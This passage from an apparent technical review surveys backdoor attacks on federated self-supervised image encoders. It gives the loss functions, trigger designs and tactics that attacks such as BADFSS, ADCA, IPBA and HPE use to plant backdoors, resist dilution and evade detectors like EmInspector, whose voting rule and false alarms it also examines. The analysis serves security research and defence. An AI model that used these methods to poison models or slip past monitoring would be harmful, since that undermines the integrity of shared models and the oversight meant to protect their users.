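| 90% | 59.1% | 70.6% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 87.9% |
| 5% | 89.6% | 89.5% |

Altering 20% or less of the pictures did about as much damage as withholding them, with differences of less than one percentage point. In a federation of 25 equal clients, each client holds 4% of the data, so an attacker would need to alter many clients' datasets to have much effect. He and colleagues trained only in one place, and a federation's averaging could change these numbers.

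One version of the noise uses the same pattern for every picture of a class, so the attacker must know the labels. This version also reduced supervised accuracy to about 10%. The version in the table doesn't require labels, but *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) notes that it has little effect on supervised learning.

### Data poisoning in a federation

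In a federation, the server averages models trained on poisoned data with models trained on clean data. *EmInspector* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a backdoor survives this averaging and concluded that data poisoning alone has minimal effect on federated self-supervised learning.

They added a trigger to every picture of a truck in CIFAR-10, or of a camel in CIFAR-100, and trained for 100 rounds. Each of the 25 clients held 2,000 unlabelled images for CIFAR-10 or 5,000 for CIFAR-100, and made ten passes over its data in each round it joined. They plot the attack success rate over time and describe it as low and unstable. When a fifth of the clients were malicious and also controlled their own training, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 96.9%.

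Too little poisoned data doesn't explain the failure on CIFAR-10. Trucks make up 10% of that dataset, whereas CTRL poisoned only 1% of its data and Saha and colleagues poisoned 0.5%.

Qian and colleagues attribute this to augmentation and averaging. They argue that each client's model learns only a weak link between the trigger and the class, and that this link varies randomly from client to client, so averaging cancels it. This is plausible because a false label trains every poisoned client's model towards the same output, whereas without labels, the clients' embeddings of trucks are only roughly aligned.

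However, the experiment doesn't separate the two causes, because it doesn't include an encoder trained centrally on the same poisoned images. Cropping alone might be enough, since the corner patches in Li and colleagues' test failed without averaging. Qian and colleagues also write that the link can form when only one of the two views contains the trigger, but Saha and colleagues' experiment suggests that such cases contribute very little.

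The data split may be a third cause. In Qian and colleagues' default non-IID split, each client holds two of CIFAR-10's ten classes. About five clients would have trucks, and roughly half of their images would carry the trigger. In Saha and colleagues' experiment, a batch of 256 images would contain only one or two poisoned ones, so the trigger was almost enough to identify the matching view. If half the batch carries the trigger, recognising it rules out only half of the negatives, and the encoder gains less from learning it. Spreading poisoned images over many clients could therefore have a different effect, though averaging might still weaken it. The CIFAR-100 split is harder to interpret, because the paper assigns each client four classes, which contain only 2,000 training images, not 5,000.

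The clients may also have trained too little. Each made about 400 passes over its data if ten clients took part in each round, as in the paper's main experiments, or about 120 if only three did, as in its pretraining. Li and colleagues trained CTRL's encoders for 500 passes. A contrastive backdoor develops only as fast as the encoder's ordinary features.

Other federated experiments show that averaging doesn't always remove poison. In the Gboard tests, sixteen devices that repeated a random phrase made the model memorise it, although the server averaged updates from 20,000 devices per round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues backdoored a supervised CIFAR-10 classifier with data poisoning alone when 20% of clients were malicious. About the same share of clients would hold truck images in Qian and colleagues' default split, but the triggers and training procedures differ too much for a direct comparison.

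Qian and colleagues' result is good evidence that a simple trigger on one class is unlikely to backdoor a small federation that trains with SimCLR, but weak evidence about stronger attacks on data. They report no federated test of CTRL. Its pattern survives cropping, so such a test would better show whether averaging alone can remove a backdoor. They also didn't test captioned images, where the attacker can write the target into the caption.

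Recent attacks on federated encoders tend to rely on malicious clients instead. *BAGEL* (2023) had already studied backdoors in federated contrastive learning. *HPE* (2026) identifies two obstacles, the small amount of poisoned data and the dilution caused by averaging. It counters the dilution by controlling the model the malicious client uploads.

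## Backdoors planted by malicious clients

An attacker who only supplies data must rely on random crops and honest training to link the trigger to a class, but a malicious client can write a loss that creates the link directly, train on it and upload the result. Qian and colleagues focused on the second kind of attack after finding that data poisoning alone had little effect on their federation.

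### A loss with two aims

The attacker picks a trigger *e* and a reference image *r*, which is a single picture of the target class, such as a truck. It keeps a copy of the clean global encoder from before the attack, with weights θ, and trains its own copy, with weights $\tilde\theta$. If *f* is the embedding, *s* is cosine similarity and $x \oplus e$ is the image *x* with the trigger added, the first part of the loss over *n* local images is

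$$L_1 = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} s\big(f(x \oplus e;\tilde\theta),\, f(r;\tilde\theta)\big) \;-\; s\big(f(r;\tilde\theta),\, f(r;\theta)\big)$$

The first term pulls the embedding of every triggered image towards the truck's embedding. The second keeps the truck's embedding where the clean encoder puts it. Without the second term, training could instead move the truck's embedding towards those of the triggered images, and it might end up far from the embeddings of all other trucks.

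The other part of the loss keeps the attack hidden, by making clean images embed as before:

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} s\big(f(x;\tilde\theta),\, f(x;\theta)\big)$$

The attacker minimises a weighted sum of the two parts. Suppose both weights are 1 and the attacker starts from the clean encoder, which gives triggered images an average similarity of 0.2 to the truck. The two similarities to the clean encoder are already 1, so the loss is −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2. The attacker can reach the lowest possible value, −3, only by raising the 0.2 to 1 while keeping the other two similarities at 1.

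Any downstream classifier built on the frozen encoder then inherits the backdoor, because its only input is the embedding. If a dog with the trigger has almost the same embedding as the reference image of a truck, the classifier gives both almost the same scores. This happens with any type of classifier, whichever clean images its owner used to train it. The owner's tests on clean images also look normal. The attack requires the classifier to have a class for the reference image and recognise it correctly, so the attacker has to guess how someone will later use the encoder.

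This loss needs no labels, and the reference image replaces the false label used in supervised training. Qian and colleagues took the idea from BadEncoder, an earlier attack on non-federated encoders.

The attack is sensitive to some of its settings. When Qian and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with squared error, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 18.6%, compared with 13.0% for a clean encoder. Switching the attackers' optimiser to Adam also made high success rates hard to reach. The balance between the two parts of the loss hardly mattered, as success rates stayed between 97% and 99% for ratios from 5:1 to 1:5. An attacker can test settings on its own machine before uploading anything, so this sensitivity gives little protection.

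### Success by share of malicious clients

The federation again had 25 clients, each holding only a few classes by default. In every round, the server picked ten clients to train a ResNet-18 with SimCLR. The attackers waited until the encoder had nearly converged, then attacked for 30 rounds, adding the trigger to all their local images.

The table shows the results when all attackers used the same trigger. Ten per cent of 25 clients is not a whole number, so the shares probably refer to the ten clients in each round.

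| Malicious share | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 success | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 70.5% | 0.8% | 45.2% |
| 10% | 56.5% | 70.4% | 16.0% | 44.1% |
| 20% | 96.9% | 70.4% | 75.3% | 44.1% |
| 30% | 99.8% | 70.2% | 96.5% | 44.1% |
| 40% | 100.0% | 69.9% | 98.7% | 44.0% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point, which an operator would be unlikely to notice. Results on STL10 were close to those on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 was harder to attack, perhaps because a triggered image has to be closer to the target than to 99 other classes. The success rate on CIFAR-100 also fluctuated considerably during the attack, so its final value depends partly on when training stopped.

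The attack also worked on IID data, succeeding 91.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 83.6% on CIFAR-100 when a fifth of the clients were malicious. Attackers could also start early. Those who began in round 5 on CIFAR-10 needed more rounds but didn't reduce clean accuracy, although earlier work on supervised federations had suggested that early attacks would.

In a second version, each malicious client trained with a different piece of the trigger, and the attackers used the complete trigger only at test time. With 20% malicious clients, this attack was nearly as effective on CIFAR-10, succeeding 95.6% of the time. With 10%, it succeeded only 16.6% of the time, close to the 13.0% rate for the clean encoder.

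The backdoor also carried over to classifiers for other datasets. With an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time when the classifier was for STL10 and 98.1% when it was for GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Across six such pairs of datasets, success ranged from 82% to nearly 100%, compared with 5% to 12% for clean encoders. The target for GTSRB was a priority road sign, so the attackers apparently knew that someone would use the encoder to recognise traffic signs.

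The attack was weakest on VGG-19, an older type of network, where a fifth of the clients achieved a success rate of only 44.0%. Larger ResNets were also somewhat harder to attack than ResNet-18, with success rates of 85% to 89%. Qian and colleagues suggest that VGG-19 resists the attack because it lacks the shortcut connections of a ResNet. But the VGG-19 encoder also had a clean accuracy of only 46.9%, against about 70% for the ResNets, and it may be harder to plant a backdoor in an encoder that separates classes badly. A fair test of their explanation would need a VGG-19 encoder as accurate as the ResNets.

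### Agreement with the global model

A backdoored encoder may differ from the honest ones in ways that weaken its influence when they are averaged. *BADFSS* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) addresses this problem with a two-stage attack.

In the first stage, the attacker adds the trigger to its own images of the target class and labels some of its other images. The attacker uses the labels only to group images by class in a supervised contrastive loss, which treats all images of one class as positives for each other. If the target class is trucks, the loss pulls the representation of a triggered truck image towards those of all other truck images, not just towards that of its own second view.

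The attacker also alters the augmentations so that the trigger appears in only one of an image's two views. By contrast, Saha and colleagues' backdoor nearly disappeared when the trigger couldn't appear in both views. The difference may come from the loss, because the supervised version already ties the trigger to the whole class.

The second stage, attention alignment, brings the backdoored encoder back towards the global one. For each layer, the attacker makes a map of where in the image the activations are strongest. If $F_i$ is the activation of channel *i* and there are *C* channels, the map is

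$$A = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i|^2$$

The attacker trains its encoder to match the global encoder's maps for clean images. To keep the backdoor from fading during this training, the attacker freezes a copy of its encoder after the first stage and trains the encoder to match the copy's maps for triggered images.

The experiments used five clients, one of them malicious, and MoCo v2. The table shows the effect of alignment.

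| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no attack | Success / clean accuracy without alignment | Success / clean accuracy with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.0% | 78.1% / 74.0% | 96.1% / 80.5% |
| GTSRB | 90.7% | 81.8% / 74.0% | 90.4% / 88.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.0% | 85.1% / 38.6% | 90.9% / 46.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 24.1% | 60.0% / 23.0% | 85.1% / 23.1% |

Alignment raised the success rate everywhere and restored most of the lost clean accuracy. It also helped other attacks. For example, it raised BadEncoder's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 60.4% to 78.9%. This is good evidence that disagreement with the global model weakens a backdoor. The second part of Qian and colleagues' loss serves the same purpose more simply, by comparing final embeddings, so alignment may not be the only solution.

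### Dilution by averaging

Even a backdoored encoder that agrees with the global one makes up only a fraction of the average. In a simple model, the backdoor in the global encoder has a strength *b* between 0 and 1, every malicious upload has full strength, and honest training removes a tenth of the backdoor a client receives. With one malicious client in ten, the next global encoder has strength 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9*b*, which settles at 0.53 over many rounds. With two in ten, it settles at 0.71. If the attackers leave, the strength falls by a tenth each round, so about a third of it remains after ten rounds.

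Real encoders are more complicated than this model, and the attack's success rate doesn't rise in proportion to the backdoor's strength. In the model, though, malicious clients can improve the attack in two distinct ways, by uploading a stronger backdoor or by making the backdoor harder for honest training to remove.

UBA (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) strengthens the backdoor in the malicious clients' uploads. In an ordinary attack, each malicious client starts every round from the global model, where averaging has weakened the backdoor, and has to rebuild it. In UBA, the malicious clients also average their models among themselves, so less of the backdoor is lost.

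*ADCA* develops the idea further. After each round, the malicious clients combine their updates and start the next round from the result:

$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \theta_{\text{start}} + \frac{\alpha_1 u_1 + \dots + \alpha_M u_M}{\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_M}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{start}}$ is the model from which the *M* malicious clients started the round, $u_j$ is client *j*'s update, and $\alpha_j$ is a score for how well that client's model weights match those of the other attackers and the last global model. If three attackers have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their updates are weighted by 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Including the global model in the score is meant to stop the group from drifting so far that a server would notice.

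ADCA also splits the trigger between the malicious clients, as in Qian and colleagues' second version. The position of the pieces made little difference, except that putting them in the four corners of the image reduced the success rate considerably. A convolutional network processes small areas at a time, so combining distant pieces into one feature is hard.

With 25 clients, five of them malicious, ADCA succeeded 86% to 97% of the time across six pairs of training and downstream datasets, compared with 62% to 71% for UBA. The comparison leaves out Qian and colleagues' simpler attack, which had higher success rates than ADCA on five of the same six pairs in its own paper. That attack ran for slightly longer and with more local training per round, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they give little reason to think that ADCA improves on it.

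It's also unclear which of ADCA's two ideas helps more. According to the paper's text, the success rate falls from 96.3% to 69.6% without the split trigger and to 87.2% without the collaboration between attackers, but the paper's table has these two results swapped.

### Triggers that people can't see

Most of these attacks use a visible patch as the trigger. Nobody else sees the patch during training, because a malicious client's training images never leave its device. The patch becomes a risk for the attacker later, when they submit an image containing it to the downstream classifier and a person may look at the image.

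*IPBA* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) first tested existing invisible triggers in a federation of five clients, one of them malicious. The table shows the range of success rates over nine pairs of training and downstream datasets.

| Trigger | Designed for | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet (slight warping of the image) | Supervised training | 4–15% |
| IBA | Supervised federated training | 9–35% |
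| CTRL (faint colour pattern) | Self-supervised training in one place | 41–67% |
| IPBA | Federated self-supervised training | 93–100% |

WaNet did no better than chance. Wang and colleagues attribute this to augmentation in contrastive training, which pulls together views with different colours and brightness, so the encoder learns to ignore such changes. A faint trigger resembles another augmentation, so the encoder learns to ignore it too. In a supporting test, a ResNet-18 had difficulty telling images with the IBA trigger from augmented images.

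They write that these invisible triggers work well in both supervised and self-supervised training but lose their effect in a federation. The first claim is doubtful for WaNet and IBA, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, found that invisible triggers made for supervised learning are less effective against self-supervised models even outside federated training. Augmentation therefore probably explains more of the failure than averaging does. CTRL, which was designed for contrastive training, lost much less of its effect.

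IPBA trains a small image-editing network to add the trigger. Its loss has three goals: the edited image should embed like the target class, its colours should differ from those of augmented images, and its features should stay close to those of clean images. With an encoder trained on STL10 and a classifier for CIFAR-10, the full method succeeded 99.9% of the time. Without the colour goal, success dropped to 42.3%, which supports the explanation about augmentation. Without the goal of staying close to clean images, the attack still succeeded 95.3% of the time, but the trigger was obvious because the edited images' structural similarity to the originals fell from 0.99 to 0.19.

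The paper's printed formula minimises the colour difference, but the text describes an attack that maximises it, so a sign is presumably wrong. When an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 was used to classify house numbers, accuracy on clean images was 71.0% with the backdoor and 63.5% without it. A backdoor shouldn't improve an encoder that much, so the accuracies may vary a good deal from run to run.

### After the attackers leave

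An attacker may not be able to take part until training ends. *HPE* is designed to make the backdoor last after the attacker leaves, partly by making it harder for honest clients' training to remove.

The attacker tracks which weights change least between rounds when it trains on clean data, and changes only those weights to plant the backdoor. Honest clients then have little reason to overwrite them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their durable text backdoor, but an image encoder has no word vectors that most clients leave unchanged, so an attacker using HPE has to search for weights that change little. The attacker also keeps its whole model within a fixed distance of the last global model.

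The other parts of the method make a few poisoned images more effective. The loss treats all images with the trigger as positives for each other and adds artificial positives. The attacker makes each artificial positive by moving a poisoned image's embedding towards the centre of another cluster, while keeping it closest to the centre of its own. The attack still worked well with only 0.2% of the data poisoned.

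The table shows what happened when the malicious client stopped and the others went on training. The comparison is with Qian and colleagues' attack.

| Rounds after the attack | HPE success | Share of peak | Earlier attack's success | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 100% | 95.8% | 100% |
| 50 | 98.3% | 98.9% | 82.9% | 86.6% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 96.7% | 58.7% | 61.3% |

(The paper prints 93.9% in place of 86.6%, which doesn't match its own success rates.)

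HPE's backdoor clearly lasts longer, but the earlier attack's trigger still worked more than half the time 100 rounds after the attacker left. Its success rate fell by 13 percentage points in the first 50 rounds and 24 in the next 50. The success rate may stay high while a backdoor gradually weakens, then drop once triggered images are no longer clearly closest to the target class. If so, HPE's backdoor might also start to fail after more than 100 rounds, which only a longer test could rule out.

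The figures appear to come from one pair of datasets, CIFAR-10 for training and STL10 for the classifier. The study didn't remove the parts of HPE one at a time, so it's not known whether the backdoor lasts because of the choice of quiet weights.

HPE and IPBA each come with a proof that the attack leaves ordinary training intact, but the proofs add little to the measured accuracy on clean images, which is better evidence. IPBA's proof assumes that the malicious client's gradient stays close to an honest one, which is most of what it needs to show. HPE's proof assumes a convex loss, which deep networks don't have. Even with that assumption, its bound on the average error doesn't shrink to zero, and the paper relies on a more precise analysis, which it only sketches, to deal with the remaining error.

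### Small federations and well-informed attackers

In BADFSS, IPBA and HPE, the standard federation has five clients and the attacker takes part in every round, so it always contributes a fifth of the average. That is realistic for a federation of five hospitals with one compromised. In a system like Gboard, which waits for at least 6,500 phones per round, the attacker would need at least 1,300 compromised phones in every round to contribute the same share.

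The tests with more clients resemble the smaller ones more than their client counts suggest. Zhang and colleagues used 80 clients, one of them an attacker, and the attack succeeded 92.2% of the time on CIFAR-10. But the server averaged eight clients per round and always included the attacker, which therefore contributed an eighth of the average. With random selection, it would have taken part in about one round in ten. *HPE* likewise put one attacker in every group of ten and reached 94.3% on CIFAR-10. Qian and colleagues' attackers had about the same share and succeeded 56.5% of the time, although they had 30 rounds and *HPE*'s default is 100.

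Making the attacker strike less often is a better test of a rare attacker. With an attack only every sixteenth round in a federation of five, BADFSS succeeded 72.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 and IPBA 77.2%. These rates are high for so few attacks during training, about six for BADFSS and twelve for IPBA. They would mean less if the researchers measured success shortly after an attack, and neither paper reports when they measured it.

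Most of the images were very small. Even STL10's 96×96-pixel images were usually shrunk to 32×32. HPE's tests on ImageNet-100 used more varied images, though not necessarily larger ones, and had success rates of 92% and 94%.

The attackers also know a lot about the target. Qian and colleagues' attack needs one picture of the target class, which is easy to find. BADFSS and HPE put their triggers on the attacker's own pictures of that class, so the attacker needs enough of these pictures and must be able to identify them in its unlabelled data. In a non-IID federation, the attacker may have none, though it could get some elsewhere.

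The six attacks come from two groups of researchers. BADFSS, IPBA, HPE and ADCA share authors at Yangzhou University, and several of Qian's co-authors also worked on UBA. Each new attack beats the older ones in its own paper, often by a wide margin. BADFSS succeeded 85% to nearly 100% of the time in its own comparison with older attacks, but 42% to 70% as a baseline for IPBA and 60% to 72% as a baseline for ADCA. Part of the drop probably reflects a difference in test setup, because BADFSS used the same dataset for training and for the downstream classifier, while the later papers used a different dataset for each. Still, the ranking of the attacks is much less certain than the basic result, obtained by both groups, that malicious clients can plant backdoors. When the Yangzhou researchers ran Qian and colleagues' attack with one malicious client in five, it succeeded 78% to 96% of the time.

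### Compared with supervised federated training

Supervised federations appear far easier to attack than self-supervised ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues kept a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier by controlling only 1% of clients, and a single malicious upload was initially almost 100% effective. Qian and colleagues' attack on a self-supervised federation succeeded 56.5% of the time with 10% malicious clients.

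Two other differences between the attacks probably matter more than the labels. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker multiplied its update to cancel out the averaging, and Qian and colleagues' attackers did not. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor was also narrower, since it affected only cars with a certain feature, while a trigger patch has to redirect any image. Zhang and colleagues added the same multiplication to BADFSS. It made almost no difference when the attacker took part in every round, but raised the success rate from 72.8% to 85.4% when the attacker took part in every sixteenth round. None of these studies reports the effect of a single enlarged upload on a self-supervised encoder.

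Dilution isn't specific to self-supervised training either. *SADBA* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes lower success rates than in local training as a general problem for backdoor attacks on federated learning. According to the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), the Chameleon attack on supervised federations counters dilution by using contrastive learning to make the backdoor more durable, so that it keeps working after the attackers stop taking part.

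Zhang and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they used four supervised attacks against a self-supervised federation. The attacks succeeded between 30% and 71% of the time, and clean accuracy fell to between 55% and 62%. This shows that a model trained with labels combines poorly with encoders trained without them. The experiment did not measure how well the same attacks would work in a federation where every client uses labels.

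None of these studies compares supervised and self-supervised models trained with the same clients, images and share of attackers. A fair comparison would also need the same number of attack rounds and the same rule on whether attackers can enlarge their updates. The comparison by Li and colleagues covered only data poisoning outside federated training.

The lack of labels should make only a small difference to malicious clients. Instead of training its model to output "truck" for triggered images, the attacker trains its encoder to output a truck's embedding. Honest clients have no triggered images in either case, so nothing in their training works directly against the backdoor. The attacker may be at a disadvantage without labels because a truck's embedding moves as the encoder learns, and the backdoor has to move with it, whereas the meaning of an output labelled "truck" stays fixed throughout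 supervised training. That should matter most early in training, but Qian and colleagues' early attack also succeeded, only more slowly.

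## EmInspector and the detection of backdoored encoders

A malicious client has to upload its encoder, so the server can examine it before averaging. Defences built for supervised federated learning mostly look for uploads that differ from the rest. Qian and colleagues tested seven of these defences against their own backdoor attack, and all seven failed. They then designed EmInspector, which instead removes the clients whose encoders most closely match everyone else's.

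### Seven defences from supervised training

The table shows the attack success rate when 20% of clients were malicious and shared one trigger.

| Defence | What the server does | CIFAR-10 | STL10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Averages all models | 96.9% | 99.5% | 75.3% |
| Krum | Keeps only the model that lies closest to its neighbours | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values of each weight, then averages the rest | 99.5% | 99.3% | 97.7% |
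| FLTrust | Trains its own model on 100 images and favours updates that point the same way | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| FoolsGold | Gives less weight to clients whose updates keep resembling each other | 100% | 100% | 86.6% |
| FLAME | Filters the updates, clips them and adds noise | 99.4% | 92.9% | 94.3% |
| RFLBAT | Reduces each model to a few dimensions and looks for a separate cluster | 99.8% | 99.2% | 97.3% |
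| FLARE | Compares the models' embeddings and treats outliers as malicious | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |

When the attackers split the trigger between them, the lowest attack success rate under any of the seven defences was 73.1%, for FoolsGold on CIFAR-100. Qian and colleagues write that existing defences all discard models that differ from the majority, but FoolsGold penalises similarity, as EmInspector does, although it compares weight updates rather than embeddings.

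On CIFAR-100, the attack succeeded more often against every defence than with no defence. Success rates on that dataset fluctuated a lot during the attack, and the attackers trained slightly differently in these tests, so the defences may not account for all of the increase. But a defence that removes honest clients would have this effect. If two of ten clients are malicious, they supply 20% of the average, and their share rises to 29% if the server discards three honest clients as outliers. Krum is the extreme case because it keeps only one model, and if that model has the backdoor, the whole federation gets it.

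### Why backdoored encoders blend in

Part of the attackers' loss keeps the embeddings of clean images where the clean global encoder puts them. Qian and colleagues found that attackers can do this while changing the weights very little. Honest clients train without this constraint, and each trains on random crops of images from a small dataset, often with only a few classes, so their encoders drift in different directions. A server that looks for outliers is therefore more likely to remove an unusual honest client than an attacker.

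Qian and colleagues plotted the embeddings that 40 honest and 10 backdoored encoders produced for the same image. The backdoored encoders' embeddings clustered tightly near the global encoder's, and the honest encoders' embeddings were scattered around them. The pattern was the same for IID and non-IID data.

EmInspector attributes the tight group to a side effect of the backdoor, which pulls all images slightly towards the target class, even those without a trigger. The proof uses the angles between embeddings. If two backdoored encoders both give a picture of a dog a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the target, each embedding is about 26° from the target. The two embeddings are then at most 52° apart, so their similarity is at least 0.62. But clean images can't be that close to the target, or clean accuracy would collapse. With a similarity of 0.3 to the target, the same argument guarantees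 only that the two embeddings have a similarity above −0.82, which is a very weak bound because the minimum is −1.

The anchor term, which hides the backdoor from users, is probably a better explanation for why the attackers resemble each other. If every attacker keeps the dog's embedding within 10° of the old one, any two attackers' embeddings of the dog are within 20° of each other, with a similarity of at least 0.94.

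Outlier detection can still work against cruder attacks. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) tested it on language models trained with poisoned client data. Krum and FreqFed, which examines the frequency components of updates, kept attack success close to zero as long as most clients were clean. They failed when a small amount of poisoned data was spread over many clients, because each update then looked normal.

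### How EmInspector votes

The server needs a few inspection images, which can be unlabelled. It passes each image *x* through every uploaded encoder. For client *i*, it adds up the cosine similarities between that client's embedding and those of all the others:

$$d_i(x) = \sum_{j \ne i} \cos\big(f_i(x), f_j(x)\big)$$

It then compares each sum with a threshold, the larger of the mean and the median of all the sums. A client at or above the threshold gets one point, and a client below it loses one. After the last image, the server removes every client with a positive score and averages the rest.

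Suppose there are six clients and embeddings have only two dimensions, so that an angle describes each one. The first two clients are malicious.

| Client | Angle | Sum of similarities | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0° | 3.13 | +1 |
| Malicious | 2° | 3.13 | +1 |
| Honest | 40° | 2.20 | +1 |
| Honest | −40° | 2.13 | −1 |
| Honest | 75° | 0.13 | −1 |
| Honest | −70° | 0.36 | −1 |

The first client's sum is cos 2° + cos 40° + cos 40° + cos 75° + cos 70°, or 3.13. The mean of the six sums is 1.85 and the median is 2.17, so the threshold is 2.17. Both attackers exceed it, but so does the honest client at 40°.

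Voting over many images usually corrects this kind of mistake, because the attackers stay close together on most images while the honest client's position changes. If the honest client exceeds the threshold on 30 of 100 images, its score is 30 − 70 = −40 and it stays in. An attacker that exceeds the threshold on 80 images scores +60. In the experiments, a malicious client exceeded the threshold on more than 70 of 100 images on average.

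Voting doesn't help an honest client whose embeddings are close to the centre on most images, perhaps because its data resemble the overall mixture. Qian and colleagues write that the threshold flags less than half the clients on any image, but in this example it flags exactly half. With an odd number of clients, the middle one can meet the threshold too, so the threshold could flag three of five clients on the same image.

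### Detection and false alarms

With EmInspector and 20% malicious clients, the attack succeeded 17.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, 8.8% on STL10 and 0.2% on CIFAR-100. The rates for a clean encoder were 13.0%, 8.8% and 0.8%. EmInspector identified every malicious client in the CIFAR-10 tests, where 10% to 40% of clients were malicious, so the 4.7-point difference on CIFAR-10 is probably due more to variation between runs than to a surviving backdoor. Clean accuracy was at most about 1.5 percentage points lower than without an attack.

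The defence needs few inspection images. Ten were enough on the two CIFAR datasets, and 50 on STL10. Photographs of traffic signs also worked as inspection images for an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, but random noise worked only when 40% of the clients were malicious.

The main drawback is that the server also removes honest clients. The threshold is relative, so some clients always exceed it, even if all are honest. When nobody attacked, the server excluded 35% of honest clients, and it would have excluded 60% with the mean alone as the threshold. The rate fell to 20% when a tenth of clients were malicious, 5% when a fifth were, and zero when two-fifths were, because a larger group of attackers makes up more of the clients above the threshold.

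Excluding a third of the clients reduced clean accuracy only slightly, from 71.1% to 70.6%. This is reassuring for CIFAR-10, where the clients have equal amounts of fairly interchangeable data, but it is weaker evidence for a federation of hospitals, where one hospital may have the only scans of a rare disease.

Qian and colleagues report that wrongly flagged honest clients always scored below 10, while malicious clients always scored above 40. If so, raising the cutoff from zero to 25 would have avoided the false alarms in their tests without missing an attacker. However, an attacker who knew the cutoff could try to stay just below it.

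EmInspector also misses clients that upload random weights. Their embeddings don't resemble any other client's, so they get low scores and the server keeps their weights in the average. The server would need a separate check to catch them.

Qian and colleagues also tried attackers who knew about the defence:

- Each attacker used a different reference image of the target class, to make the backdoored encoders less alike. With 20% or 30% malicious clients, success stayed between 14% and 16% on CIFAR-10.
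- Each attacker first trained the clean encoder on its own data and used the result as its anchor. Success was again between 14% and 16%.
- The attackers replaced cosine similarity in their loss with squared error or cross-entropy. This attack barely worked even without a defence.

None of these attackers optimised directly against the detection rule. Colluding clients can compare their own encoders, and could add a training penalty for embedding clean images too similarly. This would probably reduce clean accuracy somewhat, but honest clients' encoders also differ from one another, so moderate differences wouldn't look suspicious. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a new loss might defeat EmInspector, but expect it to be hard to design.

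### Newer attacks against EmInspector

Two attacks published in 2026 did much better against EmInspector than the original attack. The table shows the success rates of all three with the defence in place.

| Attack | Malicious clients | CIFAR-10 | STL10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | 20% | 17.7% | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| ADCA | 5 of 25 | 51.4% | 50.4% | 45.4% |
| HPE | 1 of 5 | 94.4% | 92.2% | not reported |

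EmInspector hardly affected HPE, which succeeded about 99% of the time without a defence. According to the appendix of *HPE*, Krum, FLTrust, FoolsGold, FLAME and FLARE did no better, and the attack still succeeded between 92% and 98% of the time. When the attacker also enlarged its update to offset the averaging, the attack's success rate under EmInspector rose to 96.4% on CIFAR-10 and 93.2% on STL10.

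One possible reason is that HPE's attacker has no accomplices to resemble. This can't be the whole explanation, because EmInspector caught the attackers in Qian and colleagues' test with 10% malicious clients, when a typical round of ten would have included only one. The difference in training may matter more. HPE's attacker poisons only 1% of its data, and its loss includes the ordinary contrastive loss but no term that ties clean images to their old embeddings, so its embeddings may drift much as an honest client's do. The small size of the federation could also matter, since the server has only four honest clients to compare an upload with.

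EmInspector was clearly useful against ADCA. The attack's success rate was between 85% and 93% under the other four defences that *ADCA* tested, including FLAME and FLTrust, and about half that under EmInspector. This suggests that the server removed the attackers in many rounds. ADCA's attackers start each round from a model they have averaged among themselves, which should make them resemble each other and be easier for the server to find. *ADCA* counts EmInspector among the defences that fail, and a backdoor that works half the time is still a serious problem.

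Both tables give only the final success rate and clean accuracy, so they don't show how often the server flagged the malicious clients. Without that figure, we can't tell whether a backdoor survived because those clients consistently evaded detection or because the server missed them in a few rounds. Both research groups also had a stake in their results. Qian and colleagues tested their defence against their own attack, and the Yangzhou University researchers who tested it against HPE and ADCA had designed both attacks. But an attacker needs only one method that works, so HPE's result is reason enough not to rely on EmInspector alone.

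### Inspection and secure aggregation

EmInspector requires the server to run each client's encoder separately. Secure aggregation prevents this, so a federation can't use both in their usual forms. Without secure aggregation, a curious server can attempt membership and reconstruction attacks on clients.

Clients could instead compute the embeddings of the inspection images themselves and send only those. For ten images and a ResNet-18, that is 5,120 numbers, compared with about 11 million weights. But a malicious client could compute the embeddings with a clean encoder and upload a backdoored one, so the server would need a cryptographic proof that the embeddings came from the uploaded encoder. The inspection could also run inside a trusted execution environment that releases only the average of the accepted models. Clients would then have to trust the hardware and the code it runs.

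Most newer defences have the same conflict. *BackFed* sorts defences by whether they act on the client, before aggregation, during it or afterwards. Those that filter or reweight clients' updates act before or during aggregation and need to distinguish between clients. This includes three defences from 2025:

- *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) compares the models' internal representations and repeatedly excludes the outliers, so attackers who blend in could be a problem for it.
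- *Defending the Edge* (2025) looks for clients whose representations vary too little. This is closer to EmInspector's approach, and the paper reports an average attack success rate of 1.67%, but in supervised training.
- *SABRE-FL* (2025) covers federations that tune only the prompts of CLIP. It trains a detector on embeddings of clean and triggered images, then excludes the clients with the most flagged embeddings. The detector relies on a fixed image encoder, whereas in self-supervised pretraining the encoder changes every round.

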